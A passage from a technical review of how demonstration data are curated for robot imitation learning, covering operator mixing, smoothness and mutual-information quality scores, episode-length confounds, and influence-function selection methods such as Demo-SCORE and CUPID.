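where k(1) is the all-Worse multiple. The half-and-half set's measured multiple is 1.37, which is 13 percent more than predicted, with an interval of 6 to 21 percent. To match 40 Better demonstrations, a team would expect to need 49 mixed ones and would actually need 55. On Can, the excess is 9 percent, with an interval of 1 to 17.

The excess stays between 13 and 14 percent at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. If late finishes caused it, it would shrink as the limit grew, as the gap between the groups does. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the mixed policies succeed less often than the all-Worse ones, at 47 percent against 52. No weighting of the two groups explains this, because an average of their values can't fall below the lower value. The reversal does not appear with 24 demonstrations, where the mixed and all-Worse policies succeed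 about equally often, but the excess is estimated across all the dataset sizes.

Neither a preference for finishing sooner nor the derivation of the implicit objective can explain this drop in success. The derivation assumes that a policy reproduces whole demonstrations in their original proportions, in which case the mixed policies should succeed about as often as the average of the other two groups, or 54 to 55 percent of the time.

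A real policy chooses its next movement repeatedly during an attempt, so it can start in one operator's style and continue in another's. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*. One of their operators reaches across the table and then down to a nut, while another reaches down and then across. Either route works, but a policy trained on both may follow the first for most of an attempt and switch to the second at a bad moment. In their experiments, a policy trained on one operator's Square demonstrations from robomimic succeeded 38.7 percent of the time. Adding more demonstrations from the same operator raised this to 54.3 percent, while adding demonstrations from a different operator lowered it to 27.3 percent.

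Speed can cause a similar conflict. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that differences in how fast operators move interfere with training, because the robot sees the same scene paired with movements of different sizes. Guo and colleagues regard their excess as consistent with this explanation, though they did not test it directly. Shi and colleagues report large gains from removing the speed differences from the training data, but note that this would not suit a task such as ping-pong, where success depends partly on how fast the robot moves.

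Mixing demonstrations from different operators can lower a policy's success rate even when the operators are all good. With 40 Square demonstrations, policies trained on a single Better operator averaged 0.60 higher log-odds of success than policies trained on both Better operators. A difference that size would raise a 25 percent success rate to about 38 percent. Unlike the t-shirt experiment, this comparison kept the amount of data the same. The result may also help explain why the t-shirt policy did better when it was given the operators' identities, which indicated whose style to follow.

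An engineer could reasonably drop some operators just to make the data consistent, without judging whose style is best, but the robot would still learn the style of those who remain. Gandhi and colleagues built a filter that removes a new operator's actions when they conflict with what the existing policy would do in familiar situations. For the operator whose data had lowered the success rate to 27.3 percent, filtering raised it to 37.3 percent, close to where it started. However, the filter's criterion also favours the habits of whoever recorded first.

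### How longer demonstrations get more weight

Robomimic's default sampler, the code that picks training examples, draws short sequences from the recordings and gives every starting point the same chance. Slower operators therefore get more weight, because their recordings are longer. On Square, the average Worse demonstration is 1.93 times as long as the average Better one, so in a set with equal numbers of each, the Worse demonstrations supply 1.93/2.93, or 66 percent, of the training sequences.

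The alternative is to draw a demonstration first and then a starting point within it. Each group then supplies half the examples, but a frame from a Worse demonstration counts about half as much as a frame from a Better one. Counting all frames equally is the unweighted case in the derivation of the implicit objective, while counting all demonstrations equally divides each one's weight by its length. If one demonstration is 1.93 times as long as another, which is the average ratio, this implies a reward of log 1.93, or 0.66, for the shorter one.

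Neither sampler is neutral in both senses, and papers use the word "uniform" differently. In *Re-Mix*, Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024) use it for sampling every observation–action pair equally, which gives larger datasets more weight. *ProMix* (2026) contrasts "uniform" mixing with sampling by size, which did worse.

The Worse demonstrations make up a larger share of training, but this does not explain the excess. If the prediction weights each group by its share of training sequences, the excess at 25 seconds falls from 13 to 6 percent, and the interval includes zero, but at 100 seconds the excess is still 11 percent. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another 576 Square policies, half with the default sampler and half with one that gave every demonstration an equal chance. At 25 seconds, the excess was 15 percent with the default sampler and 14 percent with the other.

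Judging by success rates, cutting the Worse share from 66 percent, a weight nobody chose, to 50 percent barely changed how many demonstrations the mixed set needed. The set's multiple at 25 seconds was 1.43 with the default sampler and 1.39 with the other. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, because the interval for the difference between the samplers extends to about 12 percent either way.

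### What the multiples mean for hiring

Suppose the mug-shelving company pays experienced operators $30 an hour and is considering cheaper, inexperienced ones. If its task behaved like Square with a 25-second limit, it would need 1.55 times as many demonstrations from them, and each would take 1.93 times as long to record. That is about three times the recording time, so the inexperienced operators would save money only if they earned less than a third as much, or about $10 an hour. Guo and colleagues call this fraction the break-even pay ratio and calculate it for two decisions:

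| Decision | 25 s limit | 100 s limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record a new dataset with Worse operators instead of Better ones | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Add Worse demonstrations to an equal number of existing Better ones | 0.24 | 0.35 |

A longer time limit for testing the robot would raise the break-even wage for the new dataset from about $10 to $14, so the choice of limit also affects who it makes sense to hire.

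The ratios are lower for adding demonstrations because mixing operators also makes the added demonstrations less useful. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones improves the policy as much as adding 18.4 Better ones would, so it takes 2.2 Worse demonstrations to match one Better one. Extra work lowers the ratios further. If each accepted Worse demonstration also required resets, retries or training that took as long as recording a Better one, the ratio for a new dataset at 100 seconds would fall from 0.47 to 0.31.

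A company should run its own test before using these figures to set wages. They come from four operators and one simulated task, and from small policies that receive the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. The intervals mostly reflect variation between training runs, so they are little help in estimating what other operators would be worth. The two Worse operators' individual multiples, 1.41 and 2.53, suggest that the choice of person could matter as much as the label.

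The decision is different for recordings the company has already paid for. Guo and colleagues added equal numbers of Worse demonstrations to sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 Better demonstrations, and the success rate rose in every case, whether measured at 25, 40 or 100 seconds. If the company deleted its inexperienced operators' recordings, its robot would probably succeed less often, but finish sooner when it did succeed.

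## Scoring demonstrations by smoothness and predictability

Engineers can give each demonstration its own quality score instead of judging demonstrations by operator. They calculate the score from the recorded images, positions and actions, without running a policy on the robot. Some scores favour predictable actions, which a policy could work out from what the robot observes. Others favour smooth motion, with few sudden changes of speed or direction. Engineers can easily mistake these scores for neutral measurements because neither property refers to the task.

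### Why predictable actions are easier to copy

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define a good dataset as one that keeps the trained policy in situations the demonstrators visited. A cloned policy makes small errors, and each error can take the robot into a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. This drift depends on two properties. *Action divergence* is the mismatch between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same state, where a state is the arrangement of the robot and the objects at one moment. *Transition diversity* is the variety of outcomes the same action can have in the same state, for instance because a nut sometimes slips in the gripper.

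Action divergence limits how far the policy can drift:

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) · E[ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s)) ]

Here ρ_π and ρ_E describe how often the policy π and the demonstrator π_E visit each state in an attempt of H steps. The sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1, and E is the average over the states the policy reaches at step t. H − t is the number of steps remaining, so in a 100-step attempt a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last. Demonstrators can reduce the mismatch by acting consistently, because a policy needs fewer examples to learn one response to a situation than several.

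To separate the two properties, Belkhale and colleagues wrote a script that steers a point around an obstacle, and added random noise either to the script's actions or to the movements that followed. Both kinds of noise spread the recordings over the same positions, but recordings with noisy movements show correct responses to unusual positions, while those with noisy actions show wrong ones. At the highest noise level, policies trained on ten demonstrations succeeded 100 percent of the time with noisy movements and 88 percent with noisy actions. In 200 scripted demonstrations of robomimic's Square task, a little more movement noise raised the success rate from 56 to 70 percent, but the largest amount cut it to 31 percent.

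Belkhale and colleagues also measured consistency in robomimic's human data, by grouping similar states and calculating how much the actions in each group varied. On the Square task, the action variance was 0.062 for the Better operators, 0.099 for the Okay ones and 0.061 for the Worse ones, while policies trained on their data succeeded 36, 12 and 2 percent of the time. By this measure the Worse operators were the most consistent, yet their data produced the worst policy. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure misses choices that affect many steps, such as which part of the nut an operator grasps. They also warn that selecting for consistent actions might leave only demonstrators from a small range of institutions.

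### Mutual information

DemInf, a method from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, scores demonstrations by the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, which measures how varied they are overall. H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The score is high when an operator takes many different actions, but the state determines which one.

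Suppose the mug-shelving company's robot has two arms, and the mug's handle points left in half the recordings and right in the other half. Either arm can place the mug equally well. Four operators could choose between the arms like this:

| How the operator chooses an arm | Entropy of the action | Entropy once the handle is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the arm nearer the handle | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
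| The nearer arm 90 percent of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| At random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always the right arm | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The operator who picks at random scores 0 although every placement succeeds. There is a practical reason for the low score, since a policy may struggle to copy an operator who makes two different movements from the same view. But the score would still be 0 if the policy could learn both movements perfectly. The operator who always uses the right arm is completely predictable and also scores 0. Hejna and colleagues include H(A) because without it the best possible data would show the same action everywhere, and the policy could ignore what it sees.

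DemInf scores each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information of the whole dataset, so the score depends on the other demonstrations. In the two-arm example, a recording contributes log₂[p(a | s) / p(a)]. Suppose one operator made a quarter of the recordings and always used the arm farther from the handle, while all the other recordings use the nearer arm. Each near-arm recording contributes log₂(0.75/0.5), or 0.58 bits, and each far-arm recording contributes log₂(0.25/0.5), or −1 bit. The far-arm operator gets the lowest score despite being perfectly consistent. If that operator had made three quarters of the recordings, the scores would swap.

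When the company keeps only positive scores, it deletes every placement made with the farther arm, and the implicit objective assigns a reward of minus infinity to using that arm. Nobody at the company preferred the nearer arm; using it was just the more common habit. This result follows from the formula, but Hejna and colleagues did not test how DemInf treats a consistent minority.

### From a formula to a score for each episode

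DemInf has to estimate the mutual information because real states and actions are not two-way choices. It first trains two variational autoencoders, one for states and one for actions. These networks compress data into a few numbers from which they can roughly reconstruct it. For robomimic data with exact object positions, each state becomes 12 numbers and each action becomes six.

The next step is the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each frame, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar frame, where the distance between two frames is the larger of their state distance and their action distance. It then counts the frames whose states lie within that distance, n_s, and those whose actions do, n_a:

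Î = constant − ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

The digamma function ψ is close to a logarithm for large counts. If operators took different actions in similar states, the estimator must search further to find k frames that match in both state and action. Many states then fall inside the search distance, so n_s grows and the score drops. Hejna and colleagues average over several values of k, limit extreme values, and take the mean over all frames in an episode.

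They advise against filtering individual frames. In the Better operators' Square recordings, the score is lowest around the grasp, because the exact moment to close the gripper is hard to predict, and highest at the start, when the arm moves freely. Filtering by frame could therefore remove the grasps and keep the easy movements between them.

On robomimic's Can task with camera images, filtering with DemInf improved on training with all 300 demonstrations by more than 10 percent. On Square, it was the only score tested that improved on the full dataset. Hejna and colleagues also tested DemInf on a real Franka arm with two tasks, putting a pen in a cup and loading a dish rack. In both, training on the half of the data that DemInf selected worked better than training on a random half. For the pen task, training on all the recordings worked slightly better still, probably because that task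 was harder and needed more data. Each policy had only 15 trials. In half of the recordings, the operator had made a mistake on purpose, such as dropping an object or taking a long detour, and naturally occurring differences are presumably harder to detect.

DemInf therefore passes the random-subset test for success, at least on these tasks. The evidence about behaviour is weaker. Hejna and colleagues remark that the robot moved better in a candy-fetching task, but they did not measure whether filtering made the robot take fewer routes or act more predictably.

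They acknowledge that the score can unintentionally favour long pauses, because a paused robot's action is very predictable. They recommend removing pauses and failed attempts first, so somebody has to decide which pauses are useless before DemInf runs. Three other risks are inferences from how the score works. It could penalise an operator who reacts to something the cameras can't see, because the reaction looks arbitrary in the recording. The same might happen when an operator moves to get a better view. Rare recoveries could also score poorly, since few similar frames exist to make them look predictable.

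### Smoothness

Smoothness scores take seconds to calculate, compared with hours for DemInf scores. They also have a long history outside robotics. Researchers who study human movement found that skilled reaching keeps jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, close to a minimum, and clinicians use smoothness to track patients' recovery. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) adapts this work to robot data in a framework called RINSE, which has two scores.

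*Spectral arc length* (SAL) uses the gripper's speed over the episode. A Fourier transform splits the speed signal into frequencies, and the score is the length of the curve that the logarithms of their amplitudes trace, with a minus sign:

SAL = − Σₖ √[ (fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)² ]

Here fₖ is the k-th frequency and Lₖ is the logarithm of its amplitude. Smooth movement gives a curve that falls steadily. Jitter makes the curve jagged and therefore longer, so scores closer to zero are better.

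*Trajectory-envelope distance* (TED) compares the gripper's path with a simplified version of itself. The algorithm divides the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, so that it does not treat a grasp as a flaw in one long movement. It fits a smooth curve to each part, pairs the recorded points with points on the curve, and averages the distance over the set of pairs P:

TED = (1/|P|) Σ √[ ‖x − x̃‖² + 0.25² θ² ]

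In each pair, x is the recorded position, x̃ the matching position on the curve, and θ the angle between the two orientations. Lower scores are better. Since a simple curve can't follow a tremor or a quick correction, those movements add to the distance.

The theoretical case comes from the squared loss, whose average is the policy's own error plus the variance of the demonstrators' actions in the same state. Training can't reduce that variance, but removing jittery recordings does. Removing the demonstrations that take one of two smooth routes around an obstacle also reduces it, but a smoothness score doesn't measure that kind of disagreement. Kulkarni and colleagues also caution that a filter must leave enough examples of the states that matter for the task.

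The table gives success rates, in percent, for diffusion policies trained on the smoothest demonstrations of several tasks. The random column averages the results from three random subsets of the same size.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | Random | TED | SAL | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block (real robot) | 50 of 200 | 52 | 84 | 84 | 68 |
| Push a block (real robot) | 100 of 200 | 59 | 88 | 84 | 68 |
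| Push a block (real robot) | 150 of 200 | 64 | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Pick and place (real robot) | 40 of 80 | 55 | 76 | 68 | 76 |
| Square, all operators | 50 of 300 | Not tested | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Square, Better operators | 50 of 100 | Not tested | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| Tool Hang | 100 of 200 | Not tested | 58 | 71 | 63 |
| Transport, all operators | 50 of 300 | Not tested | 46 | 55 | 39 |

Block pushing gives the strongest evidence. Each real-robot policy was tested in 25 trials. The best TED policy succeeded 22 times and the policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 17 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Random subsets did worse than TED subsets at every size, which is harder to attribute to chance. On Square, the Better operators' 50 smoothest demonstrations by TED gave 82 percent success and their other 50 gave 47 percent, so TED can distinguish between demonstrations with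 the same operator label.

On Tool Hang, where the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, filtering by SAL raised the success rate from 63 to 71 percent, while filtering by TED lowered it to 58. When Kulkarni and colleagues used the two scores to choose extra training data for ten simulated household tasks, average success rose from 40.6 percent to 46.2 with TED and 45.0 with SAL. The difference was larger on a task with cream cheese and butter, where success rose from 16 percent to 48 with TED but fell to 8 with SAL. An engineer who prefers smooth demonstrations still has to choose a definition of smoothness, and that choice may make the robot much better or worse at a particular task.

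In another experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues turned the scores into weights of the form exp(−λq), where q is higher for rougher demonstrations. This is the formula w = exp(r/β) from the derivation of the implicit objective, with −λq as the reward. They set λ so that a demonstration near the smooth end of the range counted ten times as much as one near the rough end, a difference in reward of log 10, or 2.3. They then fed the weights into Re-Mix, an existing procedure for setting mixture weights, and the resulting mixtures closely resembled those from Re-Mix alone. They take this as support for their scores, but Re-Mix produced both sets of mixtures, so some resemblance was likely anyway.

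Smoothness also depends on equipment. Moving the robot's arm by hand produced the smoothest demonstrations, followed by virtual-reality controllers and then a SpaceMouse, a small desktop joystick. Policy success followed the same order. If a company pooled all three kinds and kept the smoothest, it would mostly be choosing a device, along with the tasks and people that happened to go with it.

Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that TED may penalise abrupt movements that some tasks need. Hammering is one such task. A smoothness filter could also remove an operator's sudden stop when someone reaches in front of the robot. The experiments show that selection changed how often the robot succeeded, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not report whether policies trained on smooth demonstrations moved more smoothly.

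### A power score that may measure duration

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a simpler score. They take the gripper's position along each of three axes, calculate the Fourier transform, and add up the power at every frequency:

W = Σ_d Σₖ |X_d(k)|²

Here X_d(k) is the k-th Fourier component of the position along axis d. The method ranks demonstrations from low W to high and discards those with the highest W, on the reasoning that corrections and oscillations add power at high frequencies. Ranking a dataset takes ten seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf.

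They tested W on robomimic and on Layman2, in which 15 inexperienced people performed the same Can and Square tasks with more trial and error. After they discarded half of each dataset, average success over both datasets, with and without camera images, rose from 58 to 74 percent. DemInf reached 71 percent, and *CUPID* (2025), which ranks demonstrations by their estimated effect on task success, reached 53 percent. Most of the improvement came from Layman2. With exact object positions, success on Layman2 rose from 31 to 86 percent on Can and from 44 to 79 percent on Square. On robomimic's Square task, success rose from 87 to 90 percent with exact positions and fell from 87 to 85 percent with images.

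Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults, four of them aged 79 to 86, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the team used to fine-tune π0.5, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. When the team dropped the 40 percent of each person's demonstrations with the highest W, the average success rate rose from 15 to 38 percent. All five policies improved, though one went only from two successes in 20 trials to three.

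As *CuraEval* (2026) points out, the policy comparison has no random subset of the same size. There is also a problem with the formula. A standard result, Parseval's theorem, says that for a recording of T frames:

Σₖ |X(k)|² = T · Σₜ x(t)²

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions. If an engineer shuffled the frames of a recording, the gripper would appear to jump around the room, but W would stay the same. W also depends on the recording's duration. A gripper that stays still half a metre from the origin along one axis has a W of 2,500 after 100 frames and 10,000 after 200.

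As printed, W measures how long a recording is and how far the gripper was from an arbitrary origin. Sojib and colleagues do not mention subtracting the average position or correcting for length, although their code may do either. Even with both corrections, the total over all frequencies would measure how spread out the positions were, and shuffling their order would not change it. A smoothness score would have to give high frequencies extra weight or leave out low ones.

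Duration would explain why W matches robomimic's operator labels so well. On a scale where Better is 3 and Worse is 1, the half of the Square data kept by filtering on W has an average label of 2.47 out of a possible 2.67, compared with 2.34 for DemInf and 1.99 for a random half. The Worse operators' Square recordings last about twice as long as the Better operators', so if the positions were similar, their W would be about four times as high. Sojib and colleagues compared W with path length and jerk, but not with duration.

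These concerns don't invalidate the improvement on Layman2. Long recordings full of failed grasps may well be bad training data, and the team based the time limits on the longest recordings, so a slow policy still had time to finish. But if W does track duration, the filter favoured speed when its designers meant it to favour control. In a household, it would tend to drop the recordings of whoever moves most slowly, even if that person is careful rather than clumsy.

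### Detecting bad demonstrations and training a good policy

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, tests whether a score that is good at spotting defective demonstrations also produces a good policy. In the simulated task, a robot arm lifts a bowl and carries it to a plate. Bedi scripted 80 demonstrations and, in 64 of them, made the gripper open partway through the lift and drop the bowl. The other 16 were clean. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded 3.3 percent of the time, and one trained only on the 16 clean ones succeeded 93.3 percent.

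Bedi then ranked the demonstrations with seven scores, kept the top 60 under each score, trained three policies on each set, and ran each policy for 30 rollouts. The detection measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration gets a better score than a randomly chosen defective one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | What it favours | Uses separate clean recordings | AUROC | Success after filtering |
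|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | Opening the gripper late | No | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Ensemble | Late opening and smooth actions | No | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to individual clean recordings | Yes | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | Similarity to the average clean recording | Yes | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | High SAL | No | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | Typical action statistics | Yes | 0.440 | 3.3% |
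| Entropy | Little variation in the actions | No | 0.280 | 77.8% |

Gripper timing was the best detector, but it produced a policy that succeeded only 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for trajectory alignment, which had an AUROC of only 0.638. Smoothness was slightly worse than guessing as a detector, which makes sense because an arm can move just as smoothly when it drops a bowl. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), an earlier study by the same author, also concluded that scores based on actions alone miss such defects.

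Bedi's explanation is that filtering by gripper timing discarded some clean demonstrations and kept defective ones in which the gripper opened late, whereas trajectory alignment reliably removed the most harmful defects. But only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean, so any set of 60 contains at least 44 defective ones, and even a perfect ranking would reduce the defective share only from 80 to 73 percent. If the policies copied clean and defective demonstrations in proportion to their share of the data, none would succeed more than about 27 percent of the time, yet two reached 90 percent. The entropy result is even stranger, because the score usually ranked defective demonstrations above clean ones, but filtering with it raised success to 77.8 percent.

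Something other than the number of defects must have mattered, but the paper does not identify it. One possibility is that the policy, which outputs a single gripper command instead of a range of probabilities, was close to the threshold between holding the bowl and releasing it, so a small change in the data could reverse its behaviour. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for nearest neighbours and 31 for smoothness. Bedi did not train on 60 randomly chosen demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the rankings.

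The comparison between scores is also uneven, because three of them used clean recordings from outside the 80. Trajectory alignment is one of the three, so its success does not show what an engineer could achieve with only unlabelled data. Whoever picks the clean recordings is also explicitly choosing what the robot should do.

The paper contains some small errors. It says gripper timing produced the worst policy, although isolation forest's was worse, and it reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between detection and success, while its table gives about +0.07. Both figures are close to zero, so the main observation still holds for this experiment. But this is one author's study of one task and one artificial defect, with three training runs per score and, as Bedi acknowledges, more contamination than real datasets usually have. It shows that how well a score detects defective demonstrations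 can fail to predict policy success, but gives little idea how often this happens.

### The episode-length confound

A second finding from the same study is more reliable because it does not depend on how the policies trained. The defective demonstrations ran until the 500-step limit, while the successful ones ended after about 325 steps, so any score that rises or falls with recording length could identify the failures without detecting the dropped bowl. Four of the seven scores initially had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, and so did path length alone.

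Bedi removed this clue by cutting every recording to 324 steps. By that point, the gripper had already opened in 91 percent of the defective recordings. The AUROCs in the table come from these shortened recordings. AUROC fell to 0.5 for path length, from 1.000 to 0.440 for isolation forest, and from 0.979 to 0.447 for smoothness.

The drop for smoothness fits the formula for SAL. A recording twice as long has twice as many frequencies below the same limit, and the formula adds a term for each. If the curve is equally jagged from one frequency to the next, the longer recording's score will be about twice as negative. Kulkarni and colleagues did not compare SAL or TED with duration, so some of their improvement could have come from choosing shorter demonstrations. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (October 2026), an audit of published smoothness scores, does control for episode length and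 reaches the conclusion in its title.

Cutting recordings to equal length would not work for robomimic, because all of its demonstrations succeed and shortening the slow ones would remove the end of the task. The extra time also reflects how the slower operators work, whereas in Bedi's data it was a side effect of failure. A better control would be to train a policy on demonstrations filtered by duration alone. If that policy does as well as one trained on the smoothest or most predictable demonstrations, the more elaborate score adds little beyond a preference for speed. None of the experiments with DemInf, RINSE or W include this comparison.

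If the mug-shelving company filtered its demonstrations by a smoothness score that mostly tracked duration, it would in effect keep the fastest placements. The robot would then brush the glass more often, even if every placement looked smooth.

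## Selecting demonstrations by their effect on task success

The scores in the previous section come from the recordings alone, so they can't show whether a robot will succeed by copying a particular demonstration. To find out, engineers can train a policy, run it, and trace its successes and failures back to the data. To do this, they have to decide what counts as a success and under what conditions to run the robot, and those decisions affect which demonstrations they keep.

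### Filtering by the robot's own failures

A strategy that works for a person may fail for a robot that copies it. For example, an operator can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon may slip out of the gripper when the robot tries the same grasp. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) therefore start with demonstrations that all succeeded and look for the ones a robot can't reproduce reliably.

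Their method is called Demo-SCORE. The team trains a policy on all the demonstrations, saves copies of it at several points in training, and runs each copy on the task. For every copy except the last, it trains a small classifier that takes the robot's state at one moment and predicts whether the rollout will succeed. It picks the classifier that best predicts the last copy's results, then applies it to the original demonstrations and keeps a demonstration τ of T frames if:

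(1/T) Σₜ q(sₜ) > γ

Here q(sₜ) is the predicted probability of success at frame t, and γ is the classifier's average prediction over its own training rollouts. When the team did not check the classifier against a different copy of the policy, average success on a simulated version of the Square task fell from 94.4 to 88.5 percent.

The Square experiments mixed skilled human demonstrations with scripted ones that gripped the nut at its side or corner. The team used 100 rollouts from each of four copies and averaged the results over six mixtures:

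| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 79.9% |
| Less weight for demonstrations with a high training loss | 79.2% |
| All data and rollouts, with success or failure as an extra input | 87.1% |
| All demonstrations plus the successful rollouts | 88.2% |
| Demo-SCORE | 94.4% |

Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0 percent with only 10 rollouts from each of the first three copies and 50 from the last. On a second simulated task, in which two arms fit a peg into a socket, it exceeded 90 percent, while the next best method reached 79.9 percent.

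Chen and colleagues also tested five tasks on a real two-armed robot, using 100 to 125 rollouts for each. Success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks, which involved a spoon, a chocolate bar, a marker pen and a strawberry. On the fifth, filling a cup with jellybeans, the original policy never completed the task. The team scored rollouts on this task by the share of five subtasks completed instead of by overall success, and after filtering the robot completed the whole task 20 percent of the time.

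The filter tended to remove demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above and those that gripped the pen by the edge of its cap, because the robot often failed when it tried these approaches or grips. The comparisons do not include a random subset of the same size. A random subset would probably not have beaten the full dataset by 14 points on Square, but testing one could have strengthened the evidence for Demo-SCORE.

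Episode length was a problem here too. When the team tried a classifier that takes a whole trajectory, they gave it only the first 100 steps, because rollout length predicted success better than strategy did.

### How influence functions work

Demo-SCORE discards demonstrations that pass through states common in failed rollouts, but those states may be unrelated to the failures. A more direct test is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy, and see whether it succeeds more often. Testing 300 demonstrations this way would take 300 training runs, and most of the effects would be too small to measure. An influence function uses a single trained policy to estimate the effect of removing each demonstration.

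Suppose training has minimised the average loss L over n demonstrations, so its gradient ∇L is zero at the final weights θ. Now give one demonstration ξ a small extra weight ε. If ℓ(ξ; θ) is that demonstration's own loss, the new best weights θ_ε satisfy:

∇L(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(ξ; θ_ε) = 0

For a small ε, ∇L(θ_ε) is close to H(θ_ε − θ). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

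(θ_ε − θ)/ε ≈ − H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ; θ)

The extra weight moves the policy in the direction that reduces the demonstration's own loss. The inverse Hessian makes this movement small in any direction where the rest of the data would resist it. By the chain rule, any quantity f that depends on the weights changes at this rate:

influence of ξ on f = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ; θ)

### From influence to expected return

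*CUPID* takes f to be the policy's expected return J, where a rollout's return R(τ) is 1 for success and −1 for failure. J depends on how the robot's surroundings respond, which an engineer usually can't write down, let alone differentiate. The REINFORCE identity gets around this. Since ∇p equals p∇log p, and the world's responses don't depend on θ, the gradient is:

∇J = E_τ[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π_θ(a′|s′) ]

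The sum runs over the states s′ and actions a′ in a rollout τ. Putting this into the influence formula, and taking a demonstration's loss as the average over its T frames, gives its *performance influence*:

Ψ(ξ) = E_τ[ (R(τ)/T) Σ_{(s′,a′) in τ} Σ_{(s,a) in ξ} A ]

where A = − ∇log π_θ(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a; θ)

A is positive if giving a demonstration frame more weight would make the robot's action in the rollout more likely. The formula adds these effects for successful rollouts and subtracts them for failed ones. In practice, an engineer averages over a limited number of rollouts. Removing ξ should change J by about −Ψ(ξ)/n, so the engineer ranks the demonstrations by Ψ and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

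The mug-shelving company's 100 recordings, 60 fast and 40 slow, make an example that can be checked by hand. Suppose the policy chooses once between the two styles, and its only parameter is p, the probability of choosing fast. Training sets p to 0.6. The Hessian is 1/(0.6 × 0.4), and extra weight on a fast recording raises p at a rate of 0.4, while extra weight on a slow one lowers it at a rate of 0.6. For a fast recording, A is therefore 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, for each fast rollout and −1 for each slow one. For a slow recording, A is −1 for each fast rollout and 1.5 for each slow one.

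The company runs the robot 100 times. It tries the fast style 60 times and gets the mug onto the shelf in 57. It tries the slow style 40 times and succeeds in 32, because a longer movement gives it more chances to drop the mug. Successes minus failures come to 54 for fast and 24 for slow, so the scores are:

Ψ(fast) = (54 × 2/3 − 24 × 1)/100 = 0.12

Ψ(slow) = (−54 × 1 + 24 × 1.5)/100 = −0.18

Dropping one slow recording should raise J by 0.18/100. Because J runs from −1 to 1, this raises the success rate by 0.09 percentage points. Refitting the policy to the other 99 recordings gives p = 60/99 and the same rise, to two decimal places.

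Real policies need rougher approximations. CUPID compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers and approximates the Hessian. A diffusion policy has no convenient log-probability, and its training loss proved a poor substitute, so CUPID uses the squared size of the network's output instead. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which is doubtful for a large network.

Scoring demonstrations one at a time can also give the top ranks to redundant demonstrations and rank useful complementary ones too low, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TUCO*. Their method favours demonstrations that affect different rollouts than the demonstrations already chosen. They used it to pick simulated demonstrations to train on alongside real ones. On three real tasks, the chosen subsets beat the full simulated collection by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points, and also beat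 random subsets of the same size.

### When the highest-labelled data do not give the best policy

The CUPID team compared its method with DemInf, the mutual-information score, on three robomimic tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from operators of mixed skill. CUPID used 100 rollouts to rank the demonstrations. The team then trained new diffusion policies on the selected data, with three random seeds, and measured success over 500 rollouts. The team trained about 500 policies in all.

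Among the methods without access to robomimic's operator labels, DemInf kept the demonstrations with the highest average label. But policies trained on CUPID's selections matched or beat those trained on DemInf's, even though CUPID's selections had lower average labels. The comparison also included an "oracle" that removed the lowest-labelled demonstrations first. As it removed more of them, average data quality rose steadily, but success fell on two of the three tasks.

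How much filtering helped depended on the task. On Lift, where the robot picks up a cube, a policy trained on all the data already succeeded every time, and about 15 percent of the data was enough. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. This fits the earlier evidence that many Worse demonstrations of Square were just slow and still useful for training. Filtering helped most on Transport, a harder task for two arms.

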